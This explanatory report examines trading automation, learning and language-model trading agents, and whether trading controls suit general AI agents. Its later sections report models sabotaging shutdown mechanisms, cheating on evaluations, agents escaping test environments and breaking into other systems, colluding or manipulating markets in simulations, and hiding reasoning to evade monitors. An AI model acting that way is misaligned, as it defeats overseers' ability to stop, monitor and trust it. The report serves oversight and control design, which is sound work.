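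Automated execution goes further, because the trader sees only the exceptions. For example, a trader might instruct the software to send every order below $1 million to five dealers and accept the best bid, provided it is within 0.1 percent of an estimated fair price. Barchart's *MKTX Q3 Deep Dive* reports that the trading platform MarketAxess told investors its automated trades were growing by nearly 30 percent a year. Its rival Tradeweb also said in Markets Media (2026) that clients are using more automation. Both companies sell these tools, and neither claim shows what share of all bond trades is made without a person deciding each one.

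Better price data help explain the change. The share of US investment-grade bonds that go a week without trading fell from 30 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2025, according to OECD figures in EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026). More frequent trading makes it easier for software to estimate a fair price. If that reduced the chance of an error in the earlier example from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, the break-even size for a 20-minute review would rise from $1.1 million to about $6.7 million. People would then have reason to stop reviewing many trades between those two sizes.

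Traders are also giving up pricing bonds one by one. In a portfolio trade, a dealer quotes one price for a whole basket of bonds. These trades made up 13.8 percent of US corporate bond volume in June 2026, and 78 percent of the investors' traders surveyed by Coalition Greenwich that year use them. Baskets that once took a day or longer to trade can now trade in 30 minutes or less. For a basket of 300 bonds, that is at most six seconds per bond, so the trader can judge the total price and perhaps a few unusual holdings, but not every bond.

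These changes have not yet reduced the number of traders. Coalition Greenwich found that investors' trading desks were hiring modestly, while their spending on technology grew faster. Trading volume has risen by more than 14 percent a year since 2022, so each person handles more trades and decides less about most of them. In *Leading the Last Human-Only Trading Desk*, Burkhardt, whose company, Broadridge, sells trading technology, expects AI agents to take over junior traders' research into how clients' orders were executed, while senior traders use them to investigate anomalies. If he is right, firms may find it harder to train people to handle the $50 million sales, because junior traders learn partly by doing routine work.

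## Trading systems that learn, and language-model agents that trade

On bond desks, software increasingly picks the winning bid, but usually under a rule that a trader set. Other trading systems learn part of their strategy from data or experience. Some retail investors let agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, trade for them. Firms and regulators designed many of their controls for algorithms whose strategy a person could write down and explain.

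### What a test can establish

A fixed-rule algorithm, such as a simple VWAP program, always sends the same orders for the same inputs and settings. A retrained model's rules are re-estimated from newer data, perhaps every month. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and shifts toward those that have earned the highest rewards. A language-model agent receives a goal in words, plans how to reach it, and uses tools such as a news search or a broker's order system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such agents from classical algorithms because an agent adapts its strategy to pursue managers' objectives instead of executing a predetermined one.

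| System | What a tester can establish before release | What may change afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | How this version responds to any market the tester can record or invent | Other traders' reactions |
| Retrained model | The same, for the current version only | The response to identical prices, after each retraining |
| Reinforcement learning | How the finished version responds if learning has stopped, or the limits on its actions if learning continues | The strategy itself, if learning continues |
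| Language-model agent | How often it makes a given mistake in a sample of situations | Its answer to the same request, the text it reads, and the vendor's model |

Testing a language-model agent can seldom show that a mistake is impossible, only that it is rare. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent test sessions, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 sessions without a mistake, the rate could still be 0.1 percent. If 150,000 customers each ran one session a day, that rate would produce about 150 mistakes a day.

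This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real trading. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites evidence that some models do not.

A firm may also fail to notice that its system has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund that retrains a news-based strategy every month and relies on a language model licensed from a vendor. If the vendor upgrades the model, the strategy's returns can shift without setting off an alert, because no single component is broken. They argue that existing controls assume a model behaves consistently between validations.

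### What is in use in late 2026

Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered AI agents to be in limited use in systemically important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

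The Bank and the FCA also surveyed UK financial firms. Business Quarter reports that 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they do not show how many agents place trades.

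Agents may have spread faster in retail trading. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade. Many of the agents probably trade slowly enough for customers to approve each order, but a customer who wanted to do that would have less use for an agent.

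### Learning traders that collude without communicating

The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading algorithms could learn to hold back from competing with each other. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the experiments, which used a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The software keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each action in each market situation. In its standard form, it updates the estimate after each action:

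new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and γ is the weight on future profit. The software usually takes the action with the highest Q but sometimes tries another, though less often as time passes.

The simulated market had a market maker, "noise traders" who bought and sold without information, and long-term investors who did not respond to news. Q-learning algorithms acted as the speculators, who received information about an asset's value and chose how heavily to trade on it. If all the speculators trade heavily, they move the price against each other and earn less. The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with those of fully competitive speculators and of a perfect cartel.

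The algorithms earned more than competitive speculators when the market had little noise and when it had a lot, but not in between. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

When prices had little random noise, the trading systems learned to punish heavy trading. Suppose two speculators each earn $6 a round when both trade lightly and $4 when both trade heavily. If one trades heavily alone, it earns $8 that round, but the price moves beyond its usual range and the other responds by trading heavily for three rounds. The first speculator gains $2 once, then loses $2 in each of those three rounds, so it would have earned more by continuing to trade lightly. More noise presumably makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a large price move may then be random.

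With a lot of noise, the algorithms held back because they had learned the wrong lesson from bad luck. Suppose heavy trading is really worth $10 a round and light trading $8. If α is 0.1 and the software ignores future profit, one unlucky loss of $40 changes its estimate for heavy trading to

0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × (−$40) = $5.

The software now tends to trade lightly, and once it has almost stopped experimenting, it may never correct this mistake. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

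In a second set of experiments, the algorithms could also plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, they pushed its price above that value and then sold, profiting at the expense of traders who follow price trends. They developed this strategy, which resembles a pump-and-dump scheme, through learning alone.

Goldstein argues that these results are likely to carry over to real markets because the algorithms, unlike human volunteers, cannot be influenced by knowing they are in an experiment. This removes one source of error, but the simulated market still differs from real ones, where traders come and go and firms keep changing their software. Those changes could break up cooperation before it becomes established. The experiments are good evidence that collusion can arise without intent, but not that it is happening in real markets. Researchers cannot easily check whether it is, because they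 do not know which market participants use which algorithms.

Other designs may behave differently. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Q-learning investors were prone to withdraw together, as in a bank run. The ECB, which published the study, explains that each default taught them to place a lower value on staying invested, much as the unlucky loss does in the example above. Investors based on language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was more varied and unpredictable.

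### One headline and 400 agents

Language-model traders can also act alike because they share models and news sources. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If their errors were all equally correlated, with correlation ρ, that would imply

10 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) = 1.4, so ρ ≈ 0.68.

*Project Logos* (2026) compares portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow simple rules, in the same simulated market, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It was still under way in November 2026.

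Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated share market with an order book and found that language-model traders consistently followed the strategies he assigned them. This is reassuring for a firm that wants an agent to follow instructions, but it could also make a crash worse if many agents have instructions to sell when prices fall.

Wang and Saxena tested that danger and reviewed the safeguards in 15 academic designs for trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None both checked where a news item came from and confirmed it with a second source. Seven of the designs had published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Four of the seven also lacked a component that their paper or documentation described.

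These omissions are less alarming because none of the published code could send orders to a market. Anyone who used it for real trading would have to connect it to a broker, whose pre-trade controls would then apply. But those controls would not normally stop customers from selling shares they own.

The researchers then gave three language models a shareholding and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. They also sold everything after reading the hoax press release that cut the value of the US technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. That hoax fooled human investors too, so selling in response to it is not a mistake unique to AI.

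The greater danger is that many agents make the same mistake at once. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with agents that made the same decisions as the models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a separate test without a fake headline, adding 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened a crash about the size of the 2010 crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

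The US trading pause for large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, possibly because the burst of orders ended within the 15 seconds that normally precede a pause. Automatic halts that bypassed the model, and firm loss limits outside it, removed both effects.

The result depends on how much the agents sell compared with the available bids, so 400 is not a danger level for real markets. Real customers also own different shares, give their agents different instructions and run them at different times. The simulation still shows why testing one agent is not enough.

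### Two language models with pre-trade controls

Nandi and colleagues measured how pre-trade controls affect language-model traders in TradeGauntlet, a simulator they also used to test surveillance rules. They ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, both models from the AI company Anthropic. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

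Neither model triggered a conduct alert in the sessions where the task was to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other sessions the model acted as a market maker, and every alert was for a self-match, in which the model's new order traded against one of its own waiting orders. Such trades add to reported volume without changing who owns anything, and they are a form of manipulation when deliberate.

The researchers tried two remedies, a one-sentence reminder about conduct and a set of automatic checks. The checks rejected self-matches, oversized orders, orders at more than two price levels on one side, and orders that would have taken the total waiting on one side above a cap. The last column counts the lots that the model both bought and sold.

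| Market maker | Reminder | Automatic checks | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | No | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Yes | No | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | No | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | No | No | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Yes | No | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | No | Yes | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
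| Haiku | Yes | Yes | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder made Sonnet's self-matches much rarer, while the automatic checks eliminated them by design, rejecting every order that would have caused one. The checks also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15 percent. Most of that reduction was avoidable, since 63 of the 89 rejections came from the limit on price levels and only 16 from the check on self-matches. A firm could relax the price limit and keep the self-match check. For Haiku, which seldom traded with itself, the reminder reduced trading without a detectable benefit.

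The researchers also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing scheme that would evade the surveillance rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They used only one wording of the request, and a manipulator could try others or use different software.

Nandi and colleagues tested the models without tools and with extended reasoning switched off, so the study is stronger evidence about the checks than about what a more independent agent would do.

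### Which controls still work

Many existing controls depend only on the order, so it does not matter what produced it.

| Control | What it relies on | Effect of learning systems and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price, size and credit | The order and the client's account | Work as before |
| Kill switches | The power to cancel and block orders | Work as before if they bypass the model |
| Price bands and trading halts | Market prices | Still apply, but agents acting together may move prices too fast |
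| Approval of a tested version | The same behavior after release | Weaker if the system learns or a vendor changes it |
| Review by compliance staff | A strategy that someone can explain | Weaker if nobody can say why the system traded |
| Laws against spoofing and collusion | Often, proof of intent or agreement | Weaker if the conduct emerges from learning |

A limit on order size works the same way for a language model as for a trader, and ESMA expects firms to apply such limits to market makers' quotes too. But a kill switch that works by instructing the agent to stop depends on the system that may have failed.

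These systems' explanations are harder to check. A language-model agent can attach a written reason to every order, but a plausible reason is weak evidence of what produced the order. A reinforcement-learning system may produce only a table of numbers. Compliance staff may be unable to judge whether a particular sale made sense, but they can still ask what the firm tested, what limits apply and what would make the firm stop the system.

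How hard it is to prove intent depends on the trading system. The cancellation rules in Michael Coscia's program helped convict him, but a learning algorithm might arrive at a similar pattern without anyone planning it. A language-model agent could make intent easier to prove, because a customer who wants to mislead other traders may have to tell the agent so in writing. Unplanned patterns are a bigger problem for US prosecutors than for EU regulators, who often do not have to prove intent.

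### Are the current rules enough?

ESMA holds that existing rules cover AI, although neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions it. It says supervisors should check that firms consider AI in their annual self-assessment. It also wants algorithms to be explainable, and firms to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list of such uses comes up for review every year.

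The FCA also intends to rely on existing rules. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that it would hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents and hold firms to their duty to put customers' interests first, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which concerns retail finance, advises against rushing to write rules, though it expects risks to shift from firms toward the whole system.

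The Bank of England has expressed more doubt. Breeden said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of bids and offers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). When Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied that it was already running scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

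There is a good case that current rules suffice for now. Trading firms still use agents mainly for tasks such as research. When agents do trade, the firm remains responsible and its limits apply to every order. Wang and Saxena's simulation supports this view in one respect, because halts and loss limits outside the model removed the crashes, and firms and brokers know how to build both. Rules written for today's agents could also soon be outdated. On this view, supervisors should enforce the existing rules, particularly since Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

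The argument is strongest for a fault at a single firm. It is weaker for agents that all sell at once, because each firm can be within its own limits, and for collusion that nobody intended. It is less certain for retail customers, who do not have to test their agents as RTS 6 requires of firms. Under ESMA's briefing, an EU firm is responsible when it executes orders generated by another party's algorithm and is the only investment firm involved. That reasoning might extend to a broker whose customers use agents, but ESMA does not discuss this case.

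Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails for failures across many firms, like circuit breakers, or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped everyone would let somebody halt the whole market before prices had fallen 7 percent. One that stopped only AI agents would let other investors keep trading, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. If some of those agents were market makers, the switch would also remove their bids, perhaps when sellers most needed them.

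Somebody would also have to establish within minutes that AI models were the cause.

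## How far the comparison with general AI agents holds

An AI agent that trades shares still has to send its orders through a broker, and an exchange can halt trading. General AI agents do much of their work where there is no broker or exchange. They pursue goals by taking many kinds of action through software tools, such as changing code, paying invoices or answering customers, and they may direct other agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that such an agent could take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone noticed, a problem trading firms have dealt with for decades.

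### The case for copying trading's controls

Supporters of the comparison point out that markets still function after firms stopped reviewing most orders one by one, with people keeping control of the testing, limits and stops. They argue that a hierarchy of agents, in which one agent assigns work to others, could be overseen in the same way.

The argument requires that whatever made the controls effective in trading is also true of general agents. It can hold even if the controls do not prevent every failure. Knight lost its independence because of its failure, but the rest of the market kept trading.

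Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, published a mapping of trading controls to AI agents in May 2026. The blogger meelod also draws on Knight's failure in *Useful Is Not Governable*. meelod argues that once software acts by itself, people should decide what it is able to do instead of approving each action. An agent might be allowed to propose some actions, need approval to carry out others, and be unable to do the rest. For example, a coding agent could suggest a change without being able to install it. meelod would keep individual review where a person can do it properly, such as for a refund email, but not for thousands of security alerts.

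The main trading controls all have plausible counterparts:

| Control in trading | Counterpart for a general agent |
|---|---|
| Approval of a tested version | Approval of a particular model together with its instructions and tools |
| Limits on price, size and credit | Limits on spending, the number of actions and the data within reach |
| Limit on a parent order | One budget for an agent and all its sub-agents |
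| Drop copy from the exchange | Records from the bank, email service or database, to compare with the agent's own |
| Kill switch | Withdrawal of the agent's passwords and digital keys |
| Circuit breaker | A pause for all agents on a service when activity is abnormal |
| Audit trail | Logs that identify the agent behind each action |

CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, says investment firms using AI agents should treat risk limits and the triggers for calling in a person as governance decisions instead of technical settings. It advises firms to approve them through the same channels as their investment policy.

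### An agent that delegates

Suppose a company asks an agent to organize a conference. The agent may spend up to $50,000 and take up to 2,000 actions, counting each email, booking or payment as one. It has permission to write to suppliers, handle travel documents and pay invoices of up to $5,000. It creates sub-agents for the venue, travel and publicity, which create their own sub-agents.

If every agent can create five others, three rounds of delegation produce

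1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

If each one simply inherits the original budget, together they can spend 156 × $50,000 = $7.8 million, without a single payment above $5,000. This is the same weakness as a limit on child orders with no limit on the parent, and the same kind of check fixes it:

money spent by all agents + money they have committed + new payment ≤ $50,000.

If the agents have spent $31,000 and signed contracts for another $15,000, the software refuses a hotel deposit of $4,500, because the total would be $50,500. The software keeps a similar count for the 2,000 actions. The figures should come from the bank and the suppliers, in case the agents' own records are wrong.

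Sub-agents can also spend from the same budget at the same time. If $4,000 is left, two of them might each pay $3,000 and overspend it. A single ledger outside the agents therefore has to reserve the money before approving a payment, much as a broker's credit check counts orders that haven't been filled yet.

Permissions are harder to control than money because two permissions together can allow something that neither allows alone. Giving no sub-agent a permission that its parent lacks is a sensible rule, but it does not prevent this. The travel sub-agent can read guests' passport details, and the publicity sub-agent can email anyone. If the first passes the details to the second, the second can email them to a stranger, which neither could have done alone. The company therefore has to control what its agents tell each other. Child orders do not create this problem, since two orders for 200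 shares amount to an order for 400.

If the company issues every sub-agent's keys from the parent's, it can stop the whole group by withdrawing the parent's keys. This works only for sub-agents the company knows about. Chan and colleagues noted that an agent might call copies of itself or train another system, and that there was no established method for determining when it had done so. A sub-agent with its own account elsewhere would not appear in the ledger, and the kill switch would not stop it.

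### Harm without a price

Trading limits work because software can add up money and shares, but general agents can do harm that nobody adds up. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that finds, interviews and hires a company's staff over many years. If it is biased, the worst effects may become visible only when someone compares many companies. Suppose it wrongly rejects an extra 3 in every 100 qualified applicants from one group. A company with 40 such applicants a year loses about one of them and cannot distinguish this from chance. Across 1,000 such companies, the agent wrongly rejects an extra 1,200 people a year without giving any one company a reason to stop it.

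Firms can set limits on anything they can count, such as messages to outsiders, records changed or people affected. These limits restrict how far a fault can spread, but an agent limited to 100 hiring decisions a day can still make 100 bad ones. People have to check a sample of the decisions to find those. meelod accepts that such harm may never trigger anything like a price band, and uses finance as a source of questions, such as who owns each limit and which failures are unacceptable even if rare. That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that trading's controls would work for agents.

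Money can also repair most trading losses. Citigroup bore the $48 million cost of its mistaken basket, and an exchange can cancel some erroneous trades. A general agent can do harm that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a medical record. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants would take days to recover.

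A good solution is to keep individual approval for actions that are hard to reverse, much as bond traders still decide large sales one by one. If ten of the conference agent's 2,000 actions are irreversible and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them takes 20 minutes. However, someone has to identify those ten in advance, which can be hard because a series of routine emails can end in a promise the company has to keep.

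### Open-ended actions and the search for a gateway

A broker can check every order in the same way because orders have a few standard fields, but an agent's text and code have no standard format. Software can easily count an agent's emails, but detecting whether one promises a customer a refund is much harder.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

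A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the cheap cubes and the free console, and a list of permitted products would have excluded the fish. Each rule is simple in hindsight. A trading firm can apply the same few checks to millions of orders, but an agent's owner has to think of new rules for each kind of work. The losses at the newspaper show that a good result in one office does not guarantee one in another.

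Firms can make agents more like trading algorithms by giving them narrow tools. A customer-service agent might get a refund form that takes an order number and an amount, and rejects anything above $200, instead of open access to email and a bank account. This is safer, but the agent can no longer handle cases that the form's designer did not foresee, and handling those cases may have been the reason for using a general agent.

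Narrow tools help only if the agent cannot bypass them. In trading, the Market Access Rule put a broker's checks between every client and the exchange. Perez points out that agents also have a natural place for such checks. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, which a separate program has to carry out. That program is conventional software, so its owner can close its account or cut its connection whatever the model produces. This is one of the best arguments for the comparison, because a control can work without the model's cooperation.

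The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to strengthen its own controls of this kind in 2026. It had given agents internet access to test their cyber skills, and in a few runs the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It reported the incident in August and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

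AISI could do this because it controlled both the agents and their connection to the internet. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does not have to use anyone's gateway. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large groups of such agents. Online services could also refuse agents that do not come through an approved gateway, as exchanges refuse orders from non-members. But there are only a few dozen large exchanges, and most websites accept anyone.

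### Tracing an action to its owner

The Shanghai exchange could telephone Everbright within minutes of its faulty orders in 2013 because orders reach an exchange under a member's code.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Human hackers are also hard to trace, so the delay was not unique to AI, but it shows how much the exchange's quick phone call depended on labeled orders. Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was responsible, much as an exchange can block a connection without knowing what went wrong. If the agents had attacked twenty companies, each would have had to stop them separately until someone found the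 source.

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that online services could use to see which agent is making a request, and activity logs that investigators could consult later. These would help with ordinary faults, such as an agent that books 500 hotel rooms by mistake. They would help less with agents that have left their permitted channels, unless services turned away every agent without an identifier. To do that, services would need a reliable way to tell unidentified agents from people.

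Even when investigators can identify the agent, they may find several firms behind it. One company may supply the model, another the program that runs it and a third the tools, while a customer sets the goal. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that the EU's AI Act assumes more clearly defined roles. In Perez's example, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties under the Act, but the original developer may still be running the model and be better able to stop it.

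Lawmakers could assign responsibility for AI agents as the SEC did for brokers, by making one firm answer for everything that happens under its account. A company that deploys an agent cannot inspect the model inside it, but a broker often cannot inspect its client's algorithm either, and still has to limit the orders. The comparison holds up well here if the company can see and refuse the agent's actions. In the EU, the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and many agents are not high-risk under the Act.

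Complete records are also less useful when nobody can read them. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a test of AI research agents that generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need

13,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 39,000 minutes,

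or about 16 working weeks. The researchers' software arranges the events, the sub-agents' activity and a model's labels for each stretch of work on one timeline. A reviewer can trace any label back to the original text. This makes review practical, although the reviewer now depends on a model's labels to decide where to look. Trading regulators search trillions of records, but a price or a quantity means the same thing in each of them.

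### Stopping an agent halfway

A trading kill switch can leave a firm with an unhedged position, but the firm can usually quantify the risk and trade out of it. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can safely stop with the button beside it, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Stopping an AI agent that drafts reports is like stopping the escalator, but stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's patient records is closer to halting the plant.

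A halt may also leave part of the agent's work running. If the provider stops the model, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If a cloud company shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, someone can start the program again elsewhere. A halt also cannot recall messages or payments that the agent has already sent. A market maker with orders on three exchanges faces a similar problem, but one firm can cancel all the orders. An agent's model, program and tools may belong to different firms, and none of the laws and standards that Perez surveyed provides for stopping several parts at once.

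Stopping a shared model affects everyone who uses it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1. A similar order against a model that ran agents at thousands of companies would interrupt sound work along with faulty work. A market-wide trading halt also stops everyone, but a reopening auction then restarts trading in an orderly way, and the agents would have no equivalent.

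The command to stop also needs protection. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had just copied the owner's display name. Exchanges that follow FIA's advice avoid this by registering the staff who may use a kill switch.

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The study began with 1,400 reports in the public AI Incident Database and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Two language models from different companies classified each incident independently, and Perez settled the disagreements that mattered most. A stop had to interrupt the system or the harm, so an apology, a later repair or a lawsuit did not count. No stop occurred in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In 632 of these, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to order it or the technology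 did not exist.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no autonomy | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts with limited supervision | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Institutions such as courts, regulators and the companies themselves made 209 of the 241 stops, and built-in technical mechanisms triggered the other 32. This fits Knight's case, in which the staff could have disconnected the router but had no rule for when to do so.

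Stops probably succeed more often than the 80 percent figure suggests, because a stop that prevents the harm may never reach the database. Most of the incidents involved deepfakes, fraud or biased decisions, which have little in common with a runaway trading algorithm. The last row of the table is the most relevant to agents, and it suggests that the technology to stop them is often missing. But of the 30 systems in that group, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, too few to support a general conclusion. Perez also warns that the models' answers matched less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it.

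A firm can make a halt safer by dividing the work into stages that each end in a stable state. The agent moving patient records could copy them, check the copy, and switch the hospital to the new system only at the end, so that a halt before the switch would leave the old system working. This takes longer and uses more storage. Trading firms have a legal reason to accept such drawbacks, because RTS 6 requires them to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder. Only seven of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state.

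### Software that works around its controls

A faulty trading algorithm does not try to get around its limits. A hard position limit would have stopped Knight's router, because the router could not raise the limit or open an account with another broker. Trading firms have had to guard mainly against people, such as traders who might loosen their own limits.

General agents sometimes work around rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model may appear to have completed a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish their work, even though the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

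Those experiments show that models can resist being stopped, but not how often they would in ordinary use. In a set of more realistic scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misconduct, at about 16 percent. Only two of Perez's 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted, and one of those systems was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

Perez proposes putting the controls outside the agent, where it cannot alter them. Any resistance is then only text unless the program carries it out. This is sound in principle, but OpenAI had also meant its test environment to contain its agents whatever their models produced, and the agents got out in July 2026. Controls outside the agent can still fail if their own code is insecure. Unlike a broker's pre-trade controls, which have to catch an algorithm's mistakes, an agent's controls may have to withstand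 deliberate attempts to get past them.

Monitoring could reveal such attempts in time. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have a second model read an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down while planning them. In May 2026, the institute warned in a report based on 25 expert interviews that testing before release, monitoring during use and investigation afterward could all become harder (AISI, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

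AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), 45 percent of one recent model's escape attempts in the most weakly defended simulation succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The test measured the model's ability to escape more than its inclination to do so, because the researchers had told it to escape and switched off its safeguards, and the figure leaves out the 64 percent of sessions in which it refused.

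Monitors still catch many problems. Agents often go wrong by drifting from their task in small steps, and Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. Narrow tools also make monitoring easier. If the limit on refunds is $200, software can block a $5,000 refund without examining the agent's reasoning. The decline in monitorability matters most for open-ended work, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose.

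### Who steers when people set only limits

A fund manager who sells 200,000 shares through a VWAP algorithm leaves thousands of small decisions to software but still controls the result. Whatever the algorithm does within its limits, the fund sells the shares at a price close to the day's average. If the shares are worth $4 million and the price is 0.1 percent worse than it might have been, the fund receives $4,000 less.

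The limits on the conference agent settle much less. Suppose it makes 20 choices, such as the city, the main speaker and the guest list, and each has two options that fit the budget. It can then organize

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

different conferences, all within its limits. The company has ruled out overspending, but it has not chosen any of these conferences over the others.

Company directors already delegate in this way. They set budgets and goals, choose managers and review results without approving each purchase, and few people would say they have lost control of the company. But directors can question a manager who knows the reasons for a decision, and the manager risks losing a job or a reputation. Directors also meet often enough to change course. A group of AI agents might take thousands of actions between two meetings, and the directors might learn about them from a summary that another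 agent wrote.

High-frequency traders give up more control than the fund manager does. They do not choose which shares their software holds at any moment, and they have little reason to care as long as the profit and risk, which they can see on a screen within seconds, are acceptable. The company using an agent to choose its conference speakers does care who is accepted and who is turned away, and it has no running total to check whether the agent is choosing well.

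Limits can also become less effective over time. meelod describes how an assistant gains powers one at a time. One person connects a database, another automates the last click, and each change makes the assistant more useful. If people raise a limit whenever the agent reaches it, the agent's behavior determines the limit more than their judgment does. CFA Institute's advice to approve limits in the same way as investment policy would slow this process, because a senior person would have to agree to each increase.

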